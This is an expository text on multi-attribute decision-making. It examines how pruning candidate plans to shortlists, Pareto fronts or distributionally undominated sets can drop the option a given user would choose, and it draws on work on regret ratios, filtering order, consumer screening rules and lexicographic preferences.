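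With *d* attributes, the list needs at least *d* + 1 places. For any *d* plans, some weights give them all the same utility of zero or less, so with a shorter list some user loses all the utility available from the full set. In the payroll example the three plans are A, B and D. D is included because it is the best of the four for a firm that wants low savings and a slow system. With a weight of −1 on each attribute, D has utility −8, C has −10, and A and B have −12. Such a firm is hard to imagine. The firm that wants D because the choice can be undone benefits only by accident, and C still never comes first.

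*GRMR* contains no data on how often people disagree about whether more of an attribute is better, and its experiments test random weights. The example of the house buyers makes it plausible that some people do disagree, and there is no reason to assume that everyone agrees when a system generates plans for many people.

#### Ideal points

Negative weights do not help someone who wants a middling amount of an attribute. Suppose a buyer wants to live about 400 metres from the main road, close enough to walk to the bus but far enough away to sleep. Three houses are for sale, at 50, 400 and 2,000 metres. A positive weight on distance ranks the farthest house first and a negative weight ranks the nearest first, so no weight picks the middle one. *GRMR* notes that with a single attribute, the best list always consists of the items with the lowest and highest values. In this example, that list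 has a maximum regret ratio of zero but leaves out the house the buyer wants.

Psychologists call this an ideal-point preference. The person has a best level in mind for each attribute and likes a plan less the further it is from those levels. The same failure occurs with any number of attributes, because a weighted sum is always greatest at a corner of the convex hull, whatever the signs of its weights. A plan inside the hull can come first only in a tie.

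Under ideal-point preferences, dropping any plan, even a dominated one, could remove someone's favourite, because a buyer's ideal could be exactly that plan's scores. A shortlist can still limit the loss if every omitted plan is within some distance *r* of a listed one. A buyer whose favourite was omitted can then take the nearby listed plan, which is at most *r* further from their ideal. Such a list has to spread over the whole range of scores, so any one buyer will have no interest in most of it.

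If the system knows the ideal, it can score each house by how close it comes to 400 metres, so a higher score is better again. A buyer who rules out every house within 100 metres of the road has a hard requirement, which a filter can handle. The difficult case is when the system doesn't know that the person has an ideal and assumes that a higher value is always better.

### Averages over uncertain outcomes

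When a plan's outcome is uncertain, as when a payroll system expected to save a lot of money may save very little, a planning system usually scores the plan by its average on each attribute. One can calculate the utility of those averages, known as *scalarised expected returns*, or calculate the utility of each possible outcome and average the results, known as *expected scalarised returns*. The two methods always give the same result when the utility function is a weighted sum, but with other utility functions they can lead to different choices of best plan.

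*Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Röpke, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hospital patient choosing a treatment. The patient wants a balance between effectiveness and comfort, so their utility is the product of the two scores. A risky treatment has an equal chance of scoring (1, 0), fully effective but miserable, or (0, 1), comfortable but useless. A steady treatment always scores (0.45, 0.45). The risky treatment averages (0.5, 0.5), so it dominates the steady one on average scores. But both of its outcomes have a product of 0, so its expected utility is 0, compared with 0.2025 for the steady treatment. Pruning on average scores therefore removes the treatment this patient would prefer.

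*It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) explains when each calculation applies. A company that processes large numbers of videos every day can judge its method by average power use and average speed, because its results over that many videos will be close to the averages. A patient goes through the treatment only once, and so is in the same position as the commuter who could not be late on any day.

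Mertens and colleagues describe a small company where three workers share three tasks that expose them to toxic substances. The most toxic task gives an average daily dose of 17.5 to the most skilled worker, 28 to the next and 56 to the least skilled. Harm rises most steeply around a dose of 25 in one day and a total of 400 in a 30-day month. If the most skilled worker always does the task, their average daily dose stays below 25, but their monthly total reaches 525. Sharing the task lowers that total but exposes someone else to more than 25 on some days. A score for average monthly exposure would reflect the high monthly total but not the high daily doses, so someone choosing between these plans may need both figures.

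### Comparing whole distributions

Röpke and colleagues propose a stricter test for removing a plan, which compares the full range of outcomes. It starts from the chance of doing badly. For any pair of levels, such as savings of 4 and speed of 3, one can work out the probability that a plan's outcome is no higher than those levels on both attributes. A plan *distributionally dominates* another if

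1. for every pair of levels, this probability is no higher for the first plan than for the second; and
2. on at least one attribute taken alone, the first plan is strictly better in the same sense, so that its chance of falling at or below a given level is never higher and is sometimes lower.

The *distributional undominated set* contains every plan that no other plan distributionally dominates. Both treatments belong to it. The risky treatment does not dominate the steady one because it has a probability of one half of scoring no higher than (1, 0), while the steady one has a probability of zero. The steady treatment does not dominate the risky one because it never exceeds 0.5 on either attribute, while the risky one always exceeds 0.5 on one of them.

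Röpke and colleagues prove that if one plan distributionally dominates another, it also has better average scores. The set of plans that are not distributionally dominated therefore contains the whole Pareto front of average scores, along with plans that the front excludes.

#### Who the theorem covers

It would be natural to conclude that dropping a distributionally dominated plan never hurts anyone with a monotone utility. Röpke and colleagues prove something narrower. For two attributes, the dominating plan has the higher expected utility for every strictly increasing utility *u* with

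∂²*u* / ∂*x*₁∂*x*₂ ≤ 0

This *cross-derivative* measures how the value of an extra unit of one attribute changes as the other attribute rises. Under the condition, extra savings are worth no more when the payroll system is fast than when it is slow. People whose preferences satisfy it are averse to the risk of both attributes turning out badly together.

The product *x*₁*x*₂ has a cross-derivative of 1, so the theorem does not cover the patient in their own example. Suppose the firm also has two uncertain plans, adapted from a counterexample in Röpke and colleagues' appendix. Plan E gives (2.1, 4) with probability two thirds and (4.1, 2) with probability one third. Plan F gives (2, 2), (2, 4) or (4, 4), each with probability one third. Plan E distributionally dominates plan F because its chance of scoring at or below any pair of levels is never higher than F's, and it never scores as low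 as 2 on both attributes, as F sometimes does. Yet the average product is 8.3 for E and 9.3 for F, because F can score 4 on both attributes at once. A firm that multiplies the scores therefore prefers F, but the stricter test removes it.

A firm that adds the logarithms of the scores ranks outcomes that are certain in the same order as a firm that multiplies the scores. The sum of logarithms has a cross-derivative of zero, so the theorem covers this firm, and it does prefer E, by 2.12 to 2.08. Whether the guarantee applies therefore depends on a person's attitude to risk, which we can't learn from their choices among outcomes that are certain.

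#### What the larger set contains

Röpke and colleagues tested the idea on randomly generated problems in which a system makes a series of choices and earns rewards on two objectives. A *policy* is a complete way of making those choices, and corresponds to a plan. In one sample problem, they compared the best policy on the Pareto front with the best one in the distributional undominated set for two kinds of user.

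| User's utility | Best expected utility on the Pareto front | Best in the distributional undominated set | Lost by choosing from the front |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of the two objectives | 34.87 | 49.59 | 30% |
| Lower of the two objectives | 5.37 | 6.49 | 17% |

The same policy was best for both users, but it was dominated on average scores. Neither user satisfies the theorem's condition, so nothing guaranteed that the larger set would contain their best policy. It did here because it drops far fewer policies. One sample problem shows that the loss can be substantial but gives little evidence of its usual size.

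Keeping more policies makes the list very long. Across five random problems of each size, the undominated set averaged 13 policies in the smallest problems, 372 in the middle-sized ones and 639 in the largest. The Pareto front made up 40, 6 and 3 per cent of these sets respectively. Röpke and colleagues also define a smaller set, which leaves out every policy that a lottery over other policies distributionally dominates. This set still contains a best policy for everyone the theorem covers, but in the largest problems it kept 53 per cent of the undominated set, or several hundred policies. Those problems had 15 states, four actions and seven steps, and computing the undominated set took about 17 hours on average.

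The system also has to know which outcomes on different attributes occur together. Reporting a separate range for each attribute would not distinguish the risky treatment from one in which success and comfort always occur together, although the patient who multiplies them would value the second treatment at 0.5.

### Can a lottery replace a compromise?

A common argument for ignoring unsupported plans relies on average scores rather than single outcomes. Under this argument, C is dominated once lotteries are allowed, because a coin toss between A and B beats it on both average scores, so nobody needs C.

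This is correct for people who judge by averages. Rădulescu and colleagues note that random mixtures of the policies that are best for linear users are enough to cover the whole Pareto front, and Mertens and colleagues describe such mixtures as filling the gaps in it. According to a general theorem in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026), if a user's preference is any strictly increasing function of average performance on *K* objectives, then a best policy is a mixture of at most *K* deterministic policies on the front. A business that ran payroll for thousands of clients and cared only about its averages could install A for half of them and B for the rest.

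The firm in the example will install one system. Its position depends on the last two columns below.

| Option | Average scores | Product of the average scores | Average of the products | Average of the worse scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | (10, 2) | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| Plan B | (2, 10) | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| Even lottery over A and B | (6, 6) | 36 | 20 | 2 |
| Plan C | (5, 5) | 25 | 25 | 5 |

The lottery has an expected product of 20 whatever the odds, because both of its outcomes have a product of 20. Nobody ever receives (6, 6). In general, a lottery's expected utility is an average of its outcomes' utilities, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. A firm that prefers C to both A and B therefore prefers C to every lottery over the two. This holds whether the firm's utility is the product, its square or its logarithm, because it depends only on how the firm ranks the three plans.

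*AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) shows the same reversal in a small two-step problem with a utility that adds logarithms. For a user who judges by averages, an even mix of the two extreme actions is best, with a utility of log 25. For a user who goes through the process once, the mix is worth only log 9 and the middle action is worth log 16, but a weighted sum never selects the middle action. The cross-derivative of this utility is zero, so Röpke and colleagues' theorem covers this user, and users in that class need their compromise plans as much as the firm that multiplies does. Plan C also survives the lottery test for the smaller set, because the lottery over A and B has an even chance of savings as low as 2 and C has no chance of savings that low.

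If the finance department wants A and the staff want B, both sides might accept a coin toss as a fair way to settle the matter. The savings and speed scores don't measure that advantage, so the toss's average scores of (6, 6) are no evidence for it.

### When the list itself changes the choice

So far we have treated the person's preference between two plans as fixed before they see the list. Experiments on consumer choice cast some doubt on this. Marketing researchers call an option like D *asymmetrically dominated*, because C dominates it but A and B do not.

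Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, asked students to choose among products such as beers, cars and restaurants, each described by two attributes. Adding a third option that only one of the original two dominated tended to raise the share of students who chose the dominating option. This asymmetric dominance effect, or attraction effect, contradicts regularity, the usual assumption in models of choice that adding an option never makes an existing one more popular.

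Suppose 30 firms in 100 would choose C from a list of A, B and C, and 40 would choose it if D were also on the list. Pruning D would then lead ten fewer firms to choose C, even if no firm would ever choose D. The argument that keeping only the Pareto front is harmless for monotone users assumes that each plan has a fixed utility, whatever else is on the list. That assumption fails for those ten firms, because they would choose C from the list with D but not from the list without it.

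It isn't obvious that the pruning harms them. D adds no information about C's savings or speed, so one can regard D as a distraction and the shorter list as an improvement. But a firm unsure how to trade savings against speed may find that D gives it a reason to choose C that it would stand by on reflection. The experiments record only which option people chose, so they can't show which choice served them better.

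Since 2014, researchers have disputed how robust the attraction effect is. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin (2014) argued that it may be confined to products described entirely by numbers, such as a toaster oven with a durability of 7.2. In their experiments it typically disappeared when people tasted a drink, or when a photograph replaced even one of the numbers. In *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn (2014) reported 91 attempts to produce it, only 11 of which gave a reliable effect. Huber, Payne and Puto (2014) replied in *Let's Be Honest About the Attraction Effect* that many of the failures came from conditions where the effect should not be expected, for example when people already have strong preferences between the options or do not notice that one dominates another.

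Despite their titles, the papers on both sides agree that the effect appears most readily when people compare rows of numbers and have no settled view of the trade-off, and that it weakens when they can see or taste the options. A planning system that presents each plan as a row of scores creates the conditions in which the effect is strongest, especially for someone who has never had to weigh those attributes before. A firm that has already replaced two payroll systems will probably be harder to sway. Keeping dominated plans for the sake of cautious patients and house buyers who want quiet could also draw other people towards the plans that dominate them.

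## Hard requirements and the order of filtering

A *hard requirement*, such as the house buyer's refusal to live within 100 metres of the main road, is a condition that a plan must meet whatever its other merits. If a system removes every plan that fails the requirement and also prunes on scores, the order of these two steps can change which plans the person sees.

### Requirements, weights and penalties

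A heavy weight on an attribute does not work as a requirement, because a weighted sum lets a large enough gain on one attribute make up for any shortfall on another, and it keeps rewarding gains beyond the required level. If the firm wants the best payroll plan that scores at least 4 on both savings and speed, it would choose C, but C does not come first under any set of weights.

A steep penalty comes closer to enforcing a hard requirement. Suppose the firm insists on being able to undo the plan, so a system subtracts 3 points from the utility of every irreversible plan. With equal weights, A and B fall from 6 to 3, C falls from 5 to 2, and D comes first with 4. But if the system then generates an irreversible plan with scores of (8, 8), that plan beats D with a utility of 5 after the penalty, even though a firm with a hard requirement would still choose D.

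The scores run from 0 to 10, so if the weights add up to 1, no plan could overcome a penalty of more than 10. *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006) describes the extreme case, in which breaking a hard constraint carries an infinite penalty and going against an ordinary preference carries a finite one. Even a very large penalty differs from a filter when none of the candidates is reversible. The penalty then applies to all of them equally, and the system recommends the best irreversible plan. A filter returns an empty list, so the firm knows that it needs more candidates.

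### Three requirements on the payroll plans

The table applies three requirements to the plans A (10, 2), B (2, 10), C (5, 5) and D (4, 4).

| Requirement | Plans that meet it | Cube's list (A, B), then filter | Pareto front (A, B, C), then filter | Filter, then Pareto front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 4 on both scores | C, D | none | C | C |
| Savings no higher than 4 | B, D | B | B | B, D |
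| Reversible | D | none | none | D |

If the firm requires at least 4 on both scores, Cube's shortlist of A and B leaves it with no acceptable plan, even though C meets the requirement. The Pareto front includes C, so in this case the firm would lose nothing by pruning to the front before applying the minimum.

A firm might limit savings to 4 if any savings above that come from dismissing payroll staff and it has promised not to do that. The Pareto front contains A, B and C, and the filter leaves only B. Plan D would also keep the promise, but the system removed D because C dominates it, and then removed C because the firm can't accept it. If the firm puts a weight of 0.8 on savings, it prefers D, with a utility of 4.0 against 3.6 for B. If it cares only about savings, it gets 2 instead of 4, a loss of 50 per cent. The guarantee for the Pareto front does not cover the firm because its utility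 is not monotone, since raising a plan's savings from 4 to 5 makes the plan unacceptable.

If the plan must be reversible, only filtering first keeps D.

### When the order makes no difference

Filtering first never loses an acceptable plan that pruning to the front first would have kept. If no candidate dominates a plan, then no acceptable candidate does either. The two orders can therefore differ only if pruning first loses an acceptable plan *p* that no acceptable plan dominates. Some plan *q* must have dominated *p*, and *q* must fail the requirement. So the order makes no difference under this condition:

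*Whenever a plan meets the requirement, every plan that dominates it meets the requirement too.*

Without the condition, pruning first and filtering first give different results for some sets of candidates. Suppose *q* dominates *p*, but only *p* meets the requirement. If they are the only candidates, pruning first removes *p* and the filter then removes *q*, so nothing is left. Filtering first leaves *p*.

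In *Preference Queries*, Chomicki (2002) proved this as a theorem about databases. His *winnow* operator keeps every record to which no other record is preferred. The preference can be any relation that can be written as a logical formula, including Pareto dominance. He wanted to know when moving a filter would leave the answer unchanged, partly because a database usually answers a query faster if it filters early and has fewer records left to compare.

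His example is a table of books on sale, where a buyer prefers the cheaper of two copies of the same book. The winnow operator keeps only the copies the buyer most prefers. Three shops offer one title at $13.50, $14.75 and $18.80. If the buyer wants to pay less than $15, the price filter can come before or after winnow, since any copy cheaper than an acceptable one is also acceptable. If the buyer asks for prices above $15, only the $18.80 copy qualifies. Filtering first leaves the buyer with that copy, but applying winnow first keeps only the $13.50 copy, which the filter then removes.

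For Pareto dominance, the condition holds for a minimum on one or more scores, because a dominating plan scores at least as high on everything. A budget limit is therefore safe if the system gives cheaper plans higher scores. The condition fails for a maximum on a score and for a range, such as a house between 300 and 600 metres from the road. It generally fails for a requirement that no score measures, unless the dominating plans happen to meet it too.

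Known rules about the data can make the order of filtering irrelevant where it would otherwise matter. *Semantic Optimization Techniques for Preference Queries* extends Chomicki's theorem to data that obey such rules, so that the theorem's condition need hold only for records that could appear together. For example, if the law made every shop charge the same price for a given book, no copy would be preferable to another, and requiring a price above $15 would give the same result before or after choosing the preferred copies.

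A system can also make the condition hold by scoring the requirement as 1 for plans that meet it and 0 for the rest. An irreversible plan then cannot dominate a reversible one, so Plan D becomes (4, 4, 1) and stays on the front. This helps when a system prunes once for many people with different requirements. But ten such scores divide the plans into as many as 1,024 groups, and the system may have to keep plans from every group.

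Database researchers call the result of filtering first and then pruning to the front a *constrained skyline*. Preference SQL, an extension of the SQL database language, lets the user choose either order. A condition after WHERE applies before the preference, and a condition after BUT ONLY applies to what the preference has kept. An example in its documentation is a query for cars that cost at most 18,000, preferably about four years old. With WHERE, the query returns the cars closest to four years old among those within budget. With BUT ONLY, it would find the cars closest to four years old at any price and then drop the expensive ones, which might leave none. The two are easy to confuse because the documentation calls the WHERE version "constrained Skyline queries" and the BUT ONLY version "Skyline queries with constraints".

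### Shortlists smaller than the front

The exchange condition makes a minimum on a score safe only if the system keeps the whole front, and most shortlists leave some of it out. Suppose a buyer insists on at least 40 miles per gallon and then wants as much power as possible. Among the dealer's five cars, the best choice is the Ford Fusion, with 41 miles per gallon and 191 horsepower. Cube's list contains only the Prius and the Altima. The Altima does only 35 miles per gallon, so the buyer is left with the Prius, which has 134 horsepower, 30 per cent less than the Fusion. With the same list, a buyer with a linear utility loses at most 5 per cent.

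Cube gives some protection, because on every attribute a dropped plan is at most one interval ahead of the plan kept from its bucket. If the dropped plan clears every minimum by a full interval, the kept plan also meets them all. With two attributes and 20 places, an interval on the payroll plans' savings is about half a point. If speed is the last attribute, a firm that insists on savings of at least 4 will therefore find an acceptable substitute for any plan with savings above about 4.5. With six attributes and 20 places, there is only one interval per attribute, so Cube protects only the minimum on the last attribute.

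### Requirements unrelated to the scores

Suppose a tenth of all plans are reversible, and reversibility is unrelated to the scores. If plans are shortlisted only by score, each place on the list has a 90 per cent chance of going to an irreversible plan. A list of five then has about a 59 per cent chance (0.9⁵) of containing no reversible plan and a 33 per cent chance of containing exactly one. Only about one list in twelve contains two or more plans the firm could accept and choose between.

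Generating more plans doesn't help. Of 50,000 candidates, about 5,000 would be reversible, and a list of five would still miss all of them 59 per cent of the time. A longer list helps, but it takes 22 places to bring the probability of missing them all below 10 per cent. If the firm has a second, unrelated requirement that a tenth of plans meet, only one plan in a hundred is acceptable, and the list needs 230 places for the same probability. Even a system that knew the firm's weights exactly would have this problem, because the best reversible plan would come tenth in the firm's ranking on average. Filtering first would let the system choose all five plans from the 5,000 that the firm could accept.

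Plans that meet a requirement may also tend to score lower. Keeping the old payroll system available as a fallback costs money, so reversible plans probably save less. If only 2 per cent of the plans that score well enough for the shortlist are reversible, a shortlist of five will include no reversible plan about 90 per cent of the time.

### Evidence that people screen options

Marketing researchers have long studied whether people reject some options outright before weighing up the rest. They call a screening rule *conjunctive* if an option must pass a threshold on every attribute that the person screens on. Gilbride and Allenby (2004) used a study of cameras as the test case in *A Choice Model with Conjunctive, Disjunctive, and Compensatory Screening Rules*. Wamhoff and Baumgartner (2021) reanalysed the data and describe the design in *A CBC-approach accounting to screening from both sides*.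 Each of 302 people made 14 choices, each time picking one of six cameras or none. The cameras differed on eight attributes, including body style, zoom lens and price. The researchers fitted their models to 12 of the choices and tested the predictions on the other two.

In Gilbride and Allenby's model, people never choose a camera that fails their screen, and they compare the remaining cameras by adding up the value of each feature, with some random variation. The researchers couldn't observe anyone's thresholds, so they estimated them from the choices. They found that 92 per cent of the participants screened on one or more attributes.

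That figure depends on how one fits the model. When Wamhoff and Baumgartner fitted a version with minimum thresholds to the same data, about 72 per cent of the participants screened on at least one attribute. Price was the most common, at 42 per cent, followed by body style at 25 per cent. In two smaller studies, 68 per cent of students choosing printers and 82 per cent of those choosing smartphones screened on at least one attribute.

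Screening improved predictions only slightly. In the two test choices on cameras, the model with minimum thresholds predicted the right option 45.6 per cent of the time and the model without screening 44.2 per cent. The gains were about two percentage points for printers and four for smartphones. Many cameras that fail a threshold probably have a low total anyway, so the two models often agree. Wamhoff and Baumgartner point out that researchers designing such studies usually avoid attribute levels that participants would reject outright, so the studies may also understate how often people have strict requirements.

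Wamhoff and Baumgartner also allowed for maximum thresholds, and estimated that 67 per cent of the camera buyers rejected cameras that were too cheap. Because cheaper cameras scored higher on price, this requirement is a maximum on a score, which makes pruning first unsafe. Of two cameras with the same features, the cheaper dominates, so pruning would keep only that one, even if these buyers would reject it as too cheap. The evidence is weak, though. Allowing for maximums did not clearly improve the predictions for cameras, and only 5 per cent of the smartphone buyers and 3 per cent of the printer buyers appeared to have any maximum. Wamhoff and Baumgartner think that the camera buyers took a low price as a sign of poor quality. If so, these buyers really cared about quality that the listed attributes did not capture.

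### Requirements that are shortcuts

People might also screen to save effort. *Estimating Heterogeneous EBA and Economic Screening Rule Choice Models* (Gilbride and Allenby, 2006) describes an *economic screening rule*, which gives an economic reason why people use some attributes and not others to reject options. The paper compares this rule with *elimination by aspects*, in which people remove options one attribute at a time until one is left. On data from a commercial survey, the economic model did better than elimination by aspects and about as well as an equivalent conjunctive model. Choices alone may therefore not show whether a person has a strict requirement or is avoiding the work of comparing everything.

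Bell, Lee and Russell, in *An Empirical Model of Screening Rule Choice*, model the effort directly. In their model, a buyer chooses among screening rules, and the value of a rule is

(cost of thinking about one car × number of cars the rule removes) − (expected utility lost by removing them)

They fitted the model to 500 Americans who had bought a new car and had considered only compact cars. On average, considering one more car was worthwhile only if it added at least about $2,500 in expected utility. That seems high for the mental effort alone. The survey recorded which cars people had seriously considered, and most had considered only one. A buyer who had never heard of the other cars would look much the same in these data as one who wanted to avoid comparing them.

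The model also implies that the screening rules people use depend on which options are available. Bell and colleagues simulated a 10 per cent improvement in the Subaru Impreza's fuel economy. More buyers then screened on fuel economy, so more people also considered the fuel-efficient Ford Focus.

If a stated requirement is a shortcut, filtering by it first can remove the plan that the person would choose. Suppose the firm asks for savings of at least 4 only to keep the number of plans manageable. The filter would then remove a plan with scores of (3.9, 10), which the firm might gladly have accepted. The firm has less reason to take such shortcuts when a system compares the plans. The system could apply the requirement and still show the best plan that narrowly fails it, so the firm can decide whether it meant the limit strictly.

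### Known constraints and unknown ones

Boutilier and colleagues treat constraints and preferences separately. The constraints determine which options are feasible, and the system knows them from the start. It knows the person's utility function only roughly, for example from upper and lower bounds on its values. Let *U* be the set of all utility functions that fit what the system knows. The *maximum regret* of a feasible option *x* is

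the largest value of *u*(*x*′) − *u*(*x*), over every *u* in *U* and every feasible *x*′

The system recommends the feasible option with the smallest maximum regret. In a small worked example, the five feasible options have maximum regrets of 7, 10, 15, 15 and 18, so the system recommends the one with 7. Unlike the regret ratio, this regret is a difference in utility, and *U* describes what the system doesn't yet know about one person, so the system can shrink *U* by asking that person questions. It doesn't need to ask how much they would like infeasible options, because only feasible options enter the calculation.

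Suppose the system knows that the firm has ruled out savings above 4, and that the firm's weight on savings lies between 0.7 and 0.9. Only B and D are feasible. The firm loses at most 0.4 if the system recommends D, when the weight is 0.7, and at most 1.2 if it recommends B, when the weight is 0.9. The system therefore recommends D. Asking whether the weight is above 0.75 would show which plan is better.

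If nobody has told the system about the firm's promise, it compares all four plans. Plan A has the highest utility at every weight between 0.7 and 0.9, so its maximum regret is zero. The system recommends A, which the firm can't accept. It has no reason to ask anything more, because learning the weight more precisely wouldn't change its recommendation.

Asking more questions can even mislead the system. Boutilier and colleagues let a system ask a person which of two options they prefer. Suppose the system asks about A and B before it knows anything about the weight. The firm picks B, because A would break its promise. A system that assumes a weighted sum concludes that the weight on savings is below 0.5 and recommends B. But the firm's weight is actually 0.8, and it prefers D among the plans it can accept.

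In Boutilier and colleagues' account, hard constraints describe which options are available to a customer, such as the product configurations a company can supply, and the system has these constraints before it asks any questions. A promise to staff is a fact about the firm, so the system has this information only if somebody mentions it or a method for finding unstated requirements uncovers it. Even then, the system can recover plan D only if it has kept the plans it pruned and can apply the filter to the full set.

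## Priorities that allow no trade-off

A firm can rank its concerns in a fixed order without setting a minimum for any of them. For example, it might put speed first and compare savings only between plans that are equally fast. This is a *lexicographic priority*, named after the way a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only for words that share the first.

A hard requirement, by contrast, sets a level and gives no reason to exceed it. Under a *satisfy-then-maximise* rule, the firm wants a speed of at least 5 and, among plans that fast, the highest savings. If no plan reaches 5, it takes the fastest one available. The three rules give different answers on the payroll plans A (10, 2), B (2, 10), C (5, 5) and D (4, 4), where savings are listed before speed.

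| Rule | Order of the plans | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, then savings | B, C, D, A | B |
| Speed of at least 5 | B and C acceptable, A and D not | B or C |
| Speed of at least 5, then savings | C, B, D, A | C |

### Why a strict priority may have no utility function

Gerard Debreu pointed out in 1954 that no utility function can represent a lexicographic priority over two quantities that vary continuously. Osborne and Rubinstein give a short proof in *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (2023). Let speed and savings each take any value from 0 to 1, and suppose some utility function matches the firm's order.

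1. At each speed, the plan with savings of 1 is better than the plan with savings of 0. The utilities of these two plans therefore mark the ends of an interval.
2. The intervals for two different speeds never overlap, because the slower plan with full savings is still worse than the faster plan with none.
3. Every interval contains at least one fraction of whole numbers, so each speed can have a fraction of its own.
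4. It is possible to number all the fractions 1, 2, 3 and so on. Georg Cantor proved that this is impossible for all the numbers between 0 and 1, so there are too few fractions to go round.

The firm's preference is consistent, since it can rank any two plans and its rankings never go in a circle. But the preference isn't continuous, and *Coordinate-free utility theory* (2025) lists continuity among the classical conditions for a utility function. A tiny loss of speed outweighs any gain in savings, so plans with nearly equal scores can be far apart in the firm's order. Without a utility function, the regret ratio is undefined, so Cube's guarantee doesn't apply to this firm.

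The difficulty comes from the first concern, speed. *On the Utility Function Representability of Lexicographic Preferences* (Shi, Wang and Zhang, 2020) proves that a utility function exists exactly when every attribute except the least important has countably many levels. If speed comes in whole points from 0 to 10, the firm can score each plan as speed plus one eleventh of savings. Savings then add less than one point, so they fit in the gaps between speeds. If speed varies continuously, there are no gaps.

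One can also change what counts as a utility. *The Foundations of Utility* (Chipman, 1960) showed that a list of numbers, compared in dictionary order, can represent any consistent ranking. But two such lists have no obvious percentage loss between them. *Nonstandard utilities for lexicographically decomposable orderings* (Rizza, 2015) keeps a single value but extends the number system with infinitesimals, which are positive yet smaller than every ordinary positive number. The firm's utility is then speed plus an infinitesimal times savings. The regret ratio can now be computed, but it is not very useful. If two plans have a speed of 10 and the shortlist omits the one with higher savings, the firm's regret ratio is infinitesimal, even if the firm has lost all the savings it could have had.

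### What survives on a finite list

A planning system scores only finitely many plans, and Osborne and Rubinstein show that every consistent preference over a finite set has a utility function. One can build it by giving the worst plan, or plans if several tie, a utility of 1, the worst of the rest a utility of 2, and so on. For the firm that puts speed first, this gives B a utility of 4, C 3, D 2 and A 1. A list without B then has a regret ratio of 25 per cent, but as before, that figure depends on which numbers represent the preference.

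A weighted sum can also reproduce the order. Let *g* be the smallest difference between two unequal first scores, and *R* the range of the second scores. Put weight 1 on the first score and a weight *e* on the second, where

*e* < *g*/*R*

A plan with a better first score gains at least *g* on that score and loses at most *eR* on the second. Because *eR* is less than *g*, that plan always ranks higher. If two plans tie on the first score, the one with the better second score ranks higher.

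Osborne and Rubinstein describe someone in a cinema with 40 rows of 50 seats who wants to sit as far back as possible and, within a row, as far to the left as possible. Different rows are at least 1 apart and columns are at most 49 apart, so a weight of 1/50 on the column is small enough that the column never outweighs the row. For the payroll plans, *g* is 1 and *R* is 8, so the weight *e* must be less than 1/8. If *e* is 0.1, the utilities are 10.2 for B, 5.5 for C, 4.4 for D and 3 for A.

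The favourite plan of anyone with a strict priority is therefore supported, so a shortlist of all the supported plans includes it. The construction extends to more attributes, with each weight much smaller than the one before, but the last weights may be too small for a computer to add up the scores accurately. With six attributes scored from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.01, each weight has to be about a thousandth of the one before, and ordinary double-precision arithmetic loses the last one when it adds up the scores.

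### When a small loss is decisive

Most shortlists leave out some supported plans and guarantee only a small regret ratio. Suppose a firm with 10,000 employees cares first about paying them correctly, and scores each plan by the percentage of payslips it gets right. Plan G scores 100 and saves 2, while plan H scores 99 and saves 10. If the list contains only H, the firm's regret ratio is between 0 and 1 per cent, depending on the small weight *e* used to represent its preference.

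That loss is tiny by the usual standard, but H produces 100 wrong payslips a month, which the firm would not accept for any savings. A promise to keep the loss within 10 per cent is worse, since it allows a plan that gets 1,000 payslips wrong. The figure depends on where the scale starts, as Xiao and Li's objection implies. Counting only accuracy above 98 per cent would raise the loss to about 50 per cent, so a designer who knows that accuracy comes first can choose a scale that reflects this.

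Cube's list always includes a plan with the highest score on each attribute, so it happens to protect this firm unless plans tie for the highest score. An algorithm that looks for the shortest list within a permitted loss, as *GRMR* does, need not keep G if H is already on the list. Keeping the top plan on each attribute, with ties broken by the other scores, would be a sensible addition to any of these methods and would take up few places.

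### Speed of at least 5, then savings

Strict priorities favour extreme plans, which weighted sums can find, but satisfy-then-maximise rules often favour compromises. The firm that wants a speed of at least 5 and then the highest savings would choose C, but linear pruning removes it. The firm would then choose B, because A is too slow, and get savings of 2 instead of the 5 it could have had with C.

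Only the whole Pareto front serves every user who sets minimums on some attributes and then maximises another, as is also true for monotone utilities in general. For any plan on the front, a user could set minimums equal to its scores on all attributes but one and maximise the remaining attribute, and no other plan would suit them better.

A system that knows the required level can do better than show the whole front. It can replace each speed above 5 with 5, since the firm doesn't value extra speed. B and C then tie on speed, so the choice between them depends on savings. On these capped scores C is a supported plan, and if speed has weight 1, C comes first for any weight on savings below 0.6.

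#### Near ties

Someone who says that speed comes first probably doesn't mean that a hundredth of a point of speed outweighs any amount of savings. With 50,000 finely scored plans, exact ties are rare, so a strict priority on speed would usually mean ignoring savings. Treating small differences as ties avoids this, but it can make the preferences inconsistent. Suppose three plans have speeds of 6, 5 and 4 and savings of 2, 4 and 6, and the firm treats speeds within one point of each other as equal. It prefers the middle plan to the fastest and the slowest to the middle one, because each saves more. But it prefers the fastest to the slowest, because a difference of two points counts. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), Amos Tversky produced such circular preferences in experiments with gambles whose chances of winning differed slightly.

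The firm can avoid the circle by keeping every plan within one point of the fastest and then taking the one with the highest savings. This selects the middle plan. But if pruning removes the fastest plan first, the same rule selects the slowest, so removing a plan the firm would never choose changes its choice. Pruning to the Pareto front doesn't cause this, because the front always contains a plan with the highest speed.

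### How often people choose this way

In *Greedoid-Based Noncompensatory Inference* (2007), Yee, Dahan and colleagues asked 339 people to judge 32 smartphones that differed on seven features, such as brand and operating system. Some people ranked all the phones, and others ranked only those they would consider. For each person, an algorithm searched for the priority order that best fitted the ranking. The priorities could be single properties. For example, someone might put every BlackBerry first and then every remaining phone that ran Microsoft software.

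Yee and colleagues compared this model with additive models on choices they had not used for fitting. For most people, the lexicographic model predicted at least as well. The same was true of 201 people who had rated 16 computers in an earlier study. According to Shi and colleagues, about two thirds of the smartphone respondents used lexicographic rules.

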